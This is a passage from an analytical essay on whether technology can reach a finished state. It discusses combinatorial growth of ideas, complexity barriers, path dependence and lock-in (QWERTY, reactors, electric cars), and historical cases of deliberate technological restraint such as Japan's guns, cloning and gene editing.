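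| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 6,225 | 62 |
| 3 | 212 | 11,191 | 112 |
| 4 | 324 | 29,960 | 300 |
| 5 | 624 | 142,050 | 1,420 |

The number of ideas soon grows very rapidly, but so does the work of testing them. Weitzman concluded that people will never run out of possible ideas, so their capacity to make those ideas usable is the ultimate limit on growth.

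American patents show a similar pattern. Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied records going back to 1790, treating each invention as a combination of the patent office's technology codes. *Most innovations are rephrasings of past techs* (2015), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, reports that the number of codes grew exponentially until 1870 and more slowly after that, while inventors kept up the pace by combining old codes in new ways. About 40% of patents were refinements that used an existing combination. We would expect this if inventors were running out of new building blocks but not new ways to combine them. But officials decide what gets a new code, and a code is not the same as a basic capability, so the slowdown is only weak evidence that the list of capabilities is finite.

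The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. Each step brings new things within reach, as the internet did for the web browser. Kauffman also argues that nobody could list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance, since it can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. This challenges the idea of a finite list of capabilities more directly than counting combinations does, because uses are much closer to capabilities than designs are. But a list can be finite even if nobody can write it out, and most of the extra uses are trivial or easy to get some other way.

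The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without end because every solution raises new problems, so he would reject the idea that technology can be nearly finished. Yet he also holds that people can bring about anything the laws of physics permit, given the right knowledge. If something remained impossible whatever people knew, that fact would itself be a law of nature. Deutsch therefore agrees with the conjecture about each individual capability but denies that there is a final state. His argument depends on people having the right knowledge, which they might never find. Endless growth in knowledge also need not bring endless new capabilities. Mathematicians can go on proving theorems about prime numbers forever, for example, but engineers may have a use for only a few of them.

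### Do endless designs mean endless capabilities?

Weitzman's crossing of ideas provides a way to test this. Suppose people can test only 5,000 pairs in each round and one in a hundred still works, so they gain 50 ideas a round. After 1,000 rounds, they have about 50,000 ideas and 1.25 billion possible pairs, of which they have tested 0.4%. If they choose among the untested pairs at random, there is only about a 4% chance that they will ever test a particular pair that first becomes available in round 100, even if they continue forever, because the backlog grows so quickly that the pair's chances in all later rounds add up to only that much.

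Now suppose that one pair in a million would provide some capability, and that this share stays the same as the number of ideas grows. After 1,000 rounds people have tested five million pairs, and the probability that they still lack the capability is exp(−5), or 0.7%, and keeps falling towards zero with further rounds. So people can leave nearly all possible designs untried and still obtain every capability that enough designs provide. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the share stays the same. A million new cake recipes would greatly increase the number of untested pairs without helping anyone develop a malaria vaccine. However, researchers do not pick pairs at random, and those looking for a vaccine would skip the pairs that involve cake recipes.

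Bostrom seems comfortable with endless variety within fixed limits. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he imagines life after growth has stopped as "a living kaleidoscope" whose patterns keep changing under the same rules.

Whether the number of basic capabilities is finite depends on what "basic" means. If a capability is basic only when people cannot get it by combining others, the list is very short and its entries are very general, because nearly everything people do is a combination. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine, given suitable instructions, could carry out any computation that any other machine of the same general kind could. On this definition, an endless supply of programs would require only one basic capability, which people have had since the 1940s. Useful machine translation still took decades to arrive, and a forecaster who counted only universal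 computing would have missed most of what mattered about computers.

Calling a capability basic because every sufficiently advanced civilization ends up with it would make the conjecture true by definition. A safer approach is to choose the measures in advance, such as travel time or the energy a calculation takes, and count each doubling in performance as one capability. The list is then finite wherever physics sets a maximum. The speed of spacecraft, for example, can double fewer than 11 more times. But the list covers only purposes that people already have, and in 1900 nobody wanted to filter junk email. No law of physics determines how many purposes people will come to have. If technology keeps creating new ones, and enough of them are important, Deutsch could be right that there is no end to new capabilities.

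### Possible but out of reach

Even a short list of possible technologies might contain one that people could never develop. Bostrom argues that a large number of difficult steps is not enough to prevent success. If a technology needed 1,000 inventions in sequence, and each had a 1% chance of arriving every year once the previous one was in place, the sequence would take 100,000 years on average. This would still be consistent with the conjecture, which has no deadline.

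A technology can be hard to reach if the problem of developing it does not break down into steps. In a 1962 paper, the social scientist Herbert Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If each dial clicks at the right number, a burglar can set them one by one and needs about 500 tries on average. If nothing clicks until all ten are right, the burglar needs about 50 billion billion tries. Engineers can usually get feedback like the clicks by testing parts separately, such as an engine before it goes into an aircraft. Bostrom accepts that technology could stall if every way forward required extremely complex systems that tolerate no errors and that people could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts.

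He discusses two writers who saw similar barriers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices often backfire in complex systems because each one adds interactions that nobody planned for. Extra security guards, for example, increase the risk that one of them is working for the attacker. If each guard independently had a 0.1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor would be about 10% among 100 guards and 63% among 1,000. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier claimed in 2000 that software had run into a complexity barrier.

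Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, and engineers have ways to manage complexity. If three copies of a component each fail 1% of the time and the system follows the majority, it goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This works if the copies fail independently, but Perrow was worried about failures that spread from one part to another. Some systems also cannot be tested as a whole. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, arguing that nobody could trust software that had to work the first time in a nuclear war. Engineers could test individual interceptors but had no way to test the whole system under wartime conditions.

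Bostrom's main reply is that a complexity barrier in one field would not hold humanity back permanently, because biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI offer different routes to a radically changed human condition. This is a good argument against a permanent plateau, but it gives much weaker support to the conjecture, because a single important capability that could never be developed would refute it.

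A search can also be too large to finish, but its size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to find something that works. Proteins are chains of amino acids. With 20 standard amino acids, about 10¹⁰⁴ different chains of 80 are possible. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random chains of that length for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They sampled less than one in 10⁹¹ of the possibilities but found four unrelated families of proteins that bound to it. They estimated that about one random chain in 10¹¹ would do so.

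A lost 256-bit encryption key is a much worse problem, although there are only about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Only one works, and if the cipher is well designed, a nearly correct guess gives no hint. The Sun will radiate roughly 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime. A computer that erased one bit per guess at Landauer's limit for room temperature could use all that energy and still try fewer than one key in a trillion. A reversible or quantum computer might use less energy, but the search would remain hopeless in practice. The key would fit on a slip of paper, so the solution is certainly possible. However, opening one locked file is hardly an important basic capability. Broad capabilities tend to have many possible designs, which makes them easier to find, although some computer scientists claim that human-level AI is an exception.

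Finally, people may run out of time or resources. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, which is ample time for 1,000 successive inventions that take a century each, but not for ten million. Most of the metal people use remains on Earth, though it becomes scattered and harder to collect. Burning fuel, however, uses up its energy for good. If a technology takes a large amount of easily obtained fuel to develop, people could develop it today but perhaps not after burning that fuel on other things, even if the technology's benefits would have far outweighed the fuel used. Bostrom mentions material constraints, but that doesn't settle whether such a technology still counts as possible once the fuel is gone.

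## Early choices of design and whether they close off capabilities

People often settle on one of several workable designs before anyone knows which is best. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson brought this gauge to the early British railways from a mining tramway near Newcastle, where horses had pulled coal carts. Most engineers since then have preferred wider track, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence*. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway became a model for many later lines, and Stephenson's rivals for the contract wanted its gauge to be 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won, much of the world might have wider trains today.

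Economists use the term path dependence when later outcomes depend on early and sometimes accidental choices. Lock-in occurs when an early choice has become very hard to reverse. Both make it hard to believe that technology must take one particular form. They count against the completion conjecture only if choosing one design can permanently prevent people from gaining a capability that another design would have provided.

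### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the best-known model of lock-in. In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two designs, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But each design becomes more valuable as more people use it, perhaps because its makers learn to improve it or because users benefit from compatible equipment. Each adopter picks the design that is worth more to her when she arrives, and then keeps it.

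Suppose an adopter gets 10 points from the design she naturally prefers and 8 from the other, plus *k* points for every earlier adopter of the design she picks. If *n*_A and *n*_B people have already adopted A and B, someone who prefers B will nevertheless pick A when

*8 + k·n_A > 10 + k·n_B, or n_A − n_B > 2/k.*

Once A or B leads by more than 2/*k*, everyone picks it and its lead can only grow. In the run below, *k* is 1, so a lead of three is enough.

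| Adopter | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Picks | Total, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 to 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 to 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 to 1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 to 1 |

The sixth adopter prefers technology B but picks A because it has become so widespread, and everyone after her will pick A too. The order of arrival can decide the outcome by itself. If three people prefer A, three prefer B, and one group arrives before the other, all six pick the technology that the first group prefers.

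In Arthur's example *k* is 0.1, so a design has to get more than 20 adopters ahead. If people who are indifferent between the designs choose the one they naturally prefer, lock-in takes 441 adopters on average. A design that gets ten ahead before lock-in has about a 74% chance of winning. An observer who knew everything about the two designs and people's tastes could predict that one design would take over, but not which one.

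This happens only if use makes a design more attractive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, contrasts such designs with technologies like hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. Adopters of technologies like these start to favour whichever design is behind, so chance differences in who adopted first average out.

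Even when a design's early success makes further success more likely, it need not displace every rival. In an example named after the mathematician George Pólya, an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles. Before the first draw, it is equally likely to settle at any level between 0 and 1. The early draws affect that level most. If the first four balls drawn are all red, the red share will settle at five sixths on average, with only about a 3% chance of settling below half.

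White balls keep appearing in the urn, but the losing design in Arthur's model eventually gets no new adopters. If the market behaves like the urn, a design with an 80% share gets 80% of the new adopters, but under Arthur's rules it may get all of them. Competition that resembles the urn threatens the conjecture less, because a design with even a tenth of the market still has makers and users who can improve it.

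### When the worse design wins

Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes but the designs improve at different rates as more people adopt them. A is worth 10 + 0.1*n*_A and B is worth 4 + 0.3*n*_B, where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted that design. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later adopter picks A too. The first 100 adopters receive a total of 1,495 points, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all picked B.

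The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that an owner of B could profitably prevent this by selling B below cost until enough people used it, then raising the price. In this example, the owner would have to compensate only the first 20 adopters, for a total of 63 points. Arthur's result therefore holds only if nobody owns the design or people cannot foresee how much it will improve. Puffert replies that people choosing between new technologies usually lack that foresight.

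The example also shows that lock-in can be reversed if enough later adopters are offered enough to choose B. If 100 people had already picked A, this would take about 435 points in total, roughly seven times as much as at the start. That may be more than anyone is willing to offer, but improvements to B would lower the amount.

British coal wagons show how high such a cost can be. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed" wagons that British railways still used. The historian Peter Scott later estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and others owned many of the old wagons and had legal rights to compensation, and a railway would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they let customers take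 small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. The wagons survived until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and were then quickly replaced.

### Keyboards, reactors and cars

The most famous dispute about lock-in concerns the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 partly to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave learners a reason to practise on QWERTY too. August Dvorak's layout of the 1930s, which had done much better in some tests, could not displace it. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into de facto standardization on the wrong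 system".

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. It showed that the tests favouring Dvorak's layout were unreliable, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most, too little to justify retraining typists. It also argued that manufacturers could have taught people to type on other keyboards. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that manufacturers did so, and never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY first won. He also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than its rivals.

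The dispute became heated because it seemed to have implications for economic policy. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of Liebowitz and Margolis's case, criticizes the strong form of path dependence for implying that markets cannot be trusted. Who is right hardly matters for the conjecture, because people who use QWERTY can type, and typing 10% faster is not a new basic capability. Dvorak's layout has also not disappeared, since most computers let users switch to it.

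Nuclear power is a more serious case, because the designs differ in more than speed. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because of temporary circumstances. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and during the Cold War the political value of showing a peaceful use for nuclear technology mattered more than finding the most efficient reactor. Experience with the design then made it the sensible choice for later reactors. Cowan thought there were good scientific and engineering reasons to believe other designs could have been better if they had been developed as much.

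This is difficult to test because no other design has had as much development, though some had a good deal. Canada built heavy-water reactors, and Britain built gas-cooled ones. The British programme went badly. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983, and Britain later chose a light-water reactor for Sizewell B. Cowan could answer that by then the light-water design had benefited from decades of experience abroad. Either way, the light-water design's success has not prevented work on other designs from resuming. American engineers ran an experimental reactor fuelled by molten salt from 1965 to 1969 and then gave up that line of work, but China started up its own molten-salt reactor in 2023.

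Petrol engines took over the car market in a similar way. Arthur suggested that they gained a decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than their steam rivals and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He cited a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car's propulsion system could weigh about the same as a petrol car's and cost no more to fuel. If so, drivers might have had steam cars instead, with the same capability.

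Electric cars also lost to petrol cars, and people still disagree about why. In 1900 they made up more than a third of American car production. They were quiet and clean, and drivers did not have to crank them by hand. Some people attribute their decline to culture. Electric cars suited short trips around town, manufacturers advertised them to women, and many buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and adventurous. Others attribute the decline to batteries. A lead-acid battery of the time stored about 25 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 12,000 for petrol. Even if the engine wasted nine tenths of the fuel's energy, a kilogram of petrol would have moved a car nearly 50 times as far as a kilogram of battery.

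The two explanations overlap, because demand for electric cars would have given manufacturers more reason to improve batteries. But a gap that large makes it implausible that image alone decided the outcome. The later history also supports the battery explanation. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Camcorders, phones and laptops used them first, and carmakers later adopted similar cells. By 2024, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide. Petrol's long dominance did little to stop this, because progress in consumer electronics had produced the batteries that earlier electric cars lacked. The hybrid took nearly as long to return. Fortier-Dubois, writing in Asterisk, dates its invention to 1900, but Toyota was the first company to mass-produce one, in 1997.

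Sometimes an early design fails and people later get the capability from a different one. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, Kevin Kelly remembers seeing AT&T's working picture phone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It never became a common household device, but 45 years later he was making video calls.

### Would a rerun of history produce the same technology?

These cases concern one choice at a time. In a 1989 book, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again, and he predicted a radically different result. Clancy asks the same question about technology and first makes the strongest case he can for an answer like Gould's. The argument is that researchers explore the enormous number of possible combinations haphazardly and overlook many of them. A few of the options they find get an early lead,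 often by accident, and then benefit from the rich-get-richer effects that Arthur described.

Clancy thinks this case goes too far. Useful technologies may be a small part of the enormous set of possible ones, and the same may be true of forms of life. Human inventors can also survey the possibilities, which biological evolution cannot do. In some economic models, this ability is enough to sustain exponential growth even as the share of new combinations that are useful shrinks. So he doubts that a rerun would produce machines that work on principles entirely foreign to us, however much the details and their order changed.

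The two parts of Clancy's argument are compatible because they mostly concern different things. Early accidents can determine which keyboard or reactor people use, while the regularities of nature limit the principles on which any keyboard or reactor could work. The argument is a good reason to doubt that particular devices are inevitable, but a weaker reason to accept the conjecture, because Clancy claims only that major paradigms will tend to appear, and Bostrom's conjecture covers every important basic capability.

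History includes some rough equivalents of a rerun. People in the Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than 10,000 years, yet they too developed farming, cities, calendars and writing. However, Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Inca ran an empire without writing on paper or stone, and the builders of Cahokia, a large city near modern St Louis, had no writing.

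Determinists can dismiss such differences as frivolous, as the result of local resources and needs, or as having had no lasting effect. They can also say that the societies in question were not truly technological. In *No True Scotland*, Maas concentrates on this last objection and argues that nobody has found a defensible way to decide which societies count as technological. If a society counts only when it has certain technologies, then the claim that all technological societies develop them is circular. Historians cannot go by impressive remains either, because some impressive structures did not survive. In the second century CE, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at what is now Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning repeatedly set them alight and they eventually burned down completely.

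A more sophisticated determinist counts only technologies that helped cause the Industrial Revolution. Maas replies that historians disagree about which ones did. Mining matters most if cheap coal was decisive, and printing if it was the exchange of ideas. Most farming states, including some that came close, never industrialised either. He recommends admitting all these societies as evidence and then judging each case on its own terms.

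That seems right, but judging the cases on their own terms sometimes favours the determinist. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* attributes the absence of carts to the lack of large animals to pull them in Mesoamerica and to the steep terrain in the Andes. A wheelbarrow needs no animal, but it came late in Eurasia too. The earliest evidence for it dates from the fifth century BCE in Greece and the first or second century CE in China, 3,000 years or more after the first carts. Its absence from the Americas may therefore have been just an ordinary delay.

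The Inca case depends on how one describes the capability. Inca officials used khipus, which are sets of knotted cords, to keep accounts without written numerals. It is less clear that khipus could record stories. According to Sapiens, researchers have not yet confirmed that any khipu from before the Spanish conquest recorded a contemporary event. If khipus could not record stories, the Inca lacked an important capability, not just a familiar design for it.

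In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly says that proving inevitability convincingly would require reruns of history in which the same inventions arose in roughly the same order. Premodern history fails that test, but the conjecture makes no claim about order. It also concerns humanity as a whole, which did have writing and carts. The American societies show that large populations can go without an important capability for thousands of years, but we can't conclude that people there would never have developed it, because the European conquest ended their independent development.

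### When lock-in would refute the conjecture

In Arthur's model, both designs exist before anyone adopts either. People can therefore already do whatever either design can do, and the conjecture doesn't require them to keep using both. Lock-in can close off only the capabilities that the losing design would have gained through further use and improvement.

In the example where B improves faster than A, suppose that a design provides an important new capability once it is worth 30 points. B would reach 30 points after about 87 adoptions and A after 200, so choosing A delays the capability but does not prevent it. But if A stops improving at 20 points, people who stay with A will never get the capability from it.

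Even this would not be enough to refute the conjecture. Every other design that people might still develop would also have to fall short or remain blocked, and there would have to be no small market where a better design could get started. For example, one farmer often cannot switch alone from pesticides to predatory insects, because pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields can kill the insects. A group of farms can still make the switch if it is far enough from the others.

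The barrier would also have to last, with the yearly chance of overcoming it falling so fast that the chances added up to a finite sum. Most of the barriers described above weakened over time. Governments changed who owned the coal wagons, and battery makers improved a component that electric cars needed. Pests that become resistant to a chemical can likewise lead farmers to try something else. Railway gauge has been much harder to change. Spain has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion, but trains can carry people and goods on either gauge.

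No known lock-in has met all these conditions. One candidate comes from computing. The AI researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and not because it is the best idea. Neural networks, which learn from examples, ran slowly on the standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s, and most AI researchers preferred other methods. Chips designed for video games later made the networks practical. Maas mentions the hardware lottery as a possible lock-in but adds that it was not really permanent.

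The closest real example may come from prehistory. Wild horses lived in the Americas until roughly 10,000 years ago, when they died out along with many other large animals. Researchers still debate how much human hunters were to blame. The geographer Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that these extinctions left later American peoples with very few large animals to domesticate. If he is right and hunters were largely responsible, human choices in the Ice Age left two continents without horse-drawn transport for about 10,000 years. Arthur's mechanism played no part, and since the horses were extinct there, no subsidy could have reversed the loss.

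People in the Americas eventually got horses, but only because Spaniards brought them from a part of the world where horses had survived. A worldwide civilization would have no such outside source if it destroyed something that a capability required. But it would have many more people and better ways to preserve alternatives, from seed banks to technical archives, so it would be less likely to accidentally lose everything it needed.

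## Technologies deliberately delayed or given up

People sometimes deliberately stop developing a technology that they think would work. Such restraint counts against the conjecture only if it lasts forever and no other route leads to the same capability.

People have delayed or given up technologies more often than claims that technology is unstoppable suggest. In most documented cases, however, they gave up one design, or one country gave up a technology that others kept, and the capability survived.

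### Three collections of cases

Maas has compiled the longest list, which he puts at about 160 candidates in forum comments posted as MMMaas. His *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, discusses both technologies that arrived late and projects that people considered and then dropped. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The dropped projects include an early Soviet computer network and a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas rated the strength of each restraint on his working list by his own judgement, and he warns that many of the cases need much more research.

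AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then answer a fixed set of questions about each one they choose. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists eleven plausible cases that the researchers had not investigated, including airships and nuclear explosives in construction.

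In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who co-founded AI Impacts, lists about ten kinds of technology that she guesses are valuable but have advanced far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include human cloning, fracking, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. She uses the list to argue that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think.

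These collections show that restraint happens, but not how often it succeeds. Their compilers looked for cases of restraint and did not count failed attempts to stop a technology. The collections may also miss many cases because, as Maas points out, people remember frightening new weapons, while weapons that nobody built leave little or no record. The true number of cases could therefore be much higher than 160, or much lower if historians check the listed cases and reject many of them.

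The three cases that AI Impacts did investigate involve large sums. Korzekwa (2023), in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. He also reports that safety regulation has made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build, and that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But people can already build reactors, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. In both cases people restricted the use of a capability they already had, which the conjecture allows. Only geoengineering remains undeveloped.

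### Did Japan give up the gun?

The story that Japan gave up guns is the most famous example of restraint, but one of the least reliable. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese, who had used many firearms in their civil wars, stopped using them after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. He took this as proof that people can control technology. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), an early review, accepted the story but doubted his conclusion, because Japan was then a closed feudal society in a long period of peace.

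Historians of Japan reject the story that the country gave up guns, and Enomoto (2018) summarises their findings in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over all their weapons, including guns, but in practice his government cared mainly about who carried swords, because it wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. After a peasant uprising in 1637–38, the lord of another domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but the next lord returned them as soon as he took office.

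Gunmaking did decline. The shoguns, Japan's military rulers, controlled the trade, and output at Sakai, one of its main centres, fell from thousands of guns a year in the 1650s to about 500 or fewer by 1700. There were no wars to fight and few buyers for better weapons, so the old designs stayed in use. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy and copy modern guns. Japan therefore never lost the ability to make guns, but it improved them little for two centuries while it had no military rivals. Maas still lists a 250-year firearms ban among his cases, so it is safest to treat his other entries as leads to check.

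### Ten cases compared

The table gives the Japanese case as historians now describe it, along with nine others.

| What people stopped or slowed | Who | When | What ended it | The capability today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guns in Japan | The shoguns | 1600s to 1850s | Foreign warships | Japan never lost it |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | Agreed safety rules | In everyday use |
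| Funding for gain-of-function research on certain viruses | US government | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new review process | Older than the pause; new US limits since 2025 |
| Trials of strep A vaccines | US drug regulator | 1979 to 2006 | The regulator withdrew its rule | No licensed vaccine yet |
| Supersonic airliners over land | US aviation regulator | 1973 to 2025 | A presidential order to repeal the ban | Concorde flew over the sea, 1976 to 2003 |
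| Heritable genome editing | Many governments and scientists | 2015 to now | One scientist broke it in 2018 | Three edited children; embryo screening can avoid many of the same diseases |
| Human reproductive cloning | Many governments and scientists | 1997 to now | Still in force | No confirmed birth |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Its government | 1990 to now | Still in force | Nine other states have them |
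| Radiological weapons | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | 1950s to now | Still in force | Nuclear weapons do more damage |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | United States | 1961 to now | Still in force | Ordinary aircraft refuel in flight |

Two of the shortest restraints were intended to be temporary and ended once rules or review procedures were in place. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. They wanted the risks assessed first. Seven months later, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier work. By 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. The American pause on gain-of-function research,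 meaning experiments that could make a virus more dangerous, ended once officials had a procedure for reviewing proposals. President Trump ordered new restrictions on such research in May 2025.

Only the rows on cloning and the strep A vaccine concern things people have not yet obtained by any means. The American regulator withdrew its vaccine rule twenty years ago, so restraint is no longer the main reason the vaccine is missing, which leaves only cloning. Biologists announced the first cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that cloning a person is possible, though it would probably involve many failed pregnancies. But few people want a genetic copy of somebody, and a defender of the conjecture could reasonably say that being able to make one isn't important.

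### Given up as dangerous or given up as useless

People may abandon a technology out of caution or because they have found something better, and their stated reasons do not always settle which. American engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft for about 15 years and spent roughly $1 billion on them. They flew a working reactor on a bomber 47 times, although it never powered the aircraft. A crash could have scattered radioactive material. But the shielding that protected the crew was also extremely heavy, and by the time President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, long-range missiles and in-flight refuelling had removed most of the need for nuclear-powered aircraft.

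Radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a similar case. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against them in 1979, but the negotiators never finished it. Even without a treaty, no state is known to have fielded such weapons. States that leave a legal weapon alone for decades probably don't want it very much. Grace has the same doubt about the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on her own list, and says that maybe they "just aren't useful".

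Maas warns against taking this reasoning too far. Once a state has turned down a technology, later observers tend to assume that the technology was never viable, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been. In a few of his cases, treaty commitments, public pressure or worries about risk seem to have made a real difference. In others, states held back because of bureaucratic infighting or political instability. He concludes that states have held back more often than one would predict from their narrow interests, and more often than people at the time expected.

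One test of restraint is whether it lasts when the technology becomes more useful to somebody. In 1964 the United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have released radiation along its flight path. Ballistic missiles did the job better. Russia, which wants weapons that can get around American missile defences, announced a similar missile in 2018 and claimed in October 2025 to have flown one for 14,000 kilometres. In 1993 the United States also cancelled a plan for missile interceptors in orbit, but the plan returned in 2025, when President Trump ordered a national missile shield. Both cancelled projects are on Maas's list. In both cases, the restraint depended at least partly on a judgement that the weapon was not worth having, and it weakened when a government decided otherwise.

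AI Impacts tries to avoid the problem by requiring that somebody stood to gain, but this is hard to establish. Korzekwa considers this difficulty the main reason to doubt that his three cases show strong resistance to temptation. An earlier covid vaccine would have saved many lives, for example, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which power companies cannot sell.

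### When restraint held and when it failed

Restraint is easiest when it gives up little. Cloning people would not make firms rich or armies stronger, and people who want children have other ways to have them. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to declare all human cloning incompatible with human dignity, according to UN News Centre's *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008). The declaration is not binding and some countries have no law against reproductive cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. Grace finds the lack of interest in genetically modifying people more surprising, because she thinks it would make a country more competitive. But a government would wait about twenty years for the benefit, which may be why so few have shown interest.

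Nuclear weapons offer a much larger advantage, yet by Maas's count, most of the 31 to 38 programmes that states considered or began ended without a lasting arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, which was also helping to defend them. Making the material for a bomb requires large, specialised plants, which inspectors and spies can look for. Biological weapons are easier to hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which has no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme.

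Restraint is even more fragile when a few people can break it. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should not make genetic changes that patients would pass on to their descendants (UN News 2015). Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, and a third child followed. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other scientist is known to have repeated the experiment. The norm therefore survived, but he had already shown that the experiment could be done. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

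Professional norms can be strong even without a treaty. Korzekwa argues that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Professional norms can change quickly in a small field, though. Scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

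Restraint can also reinforce itself. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less, and nuclear power stayed expensive compared with its rivals. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, although the experiments would help determine whether it is. Such restraint lowers the yearly chance of invention because it reduces effort and also stops the technology from becoming easier to develop.

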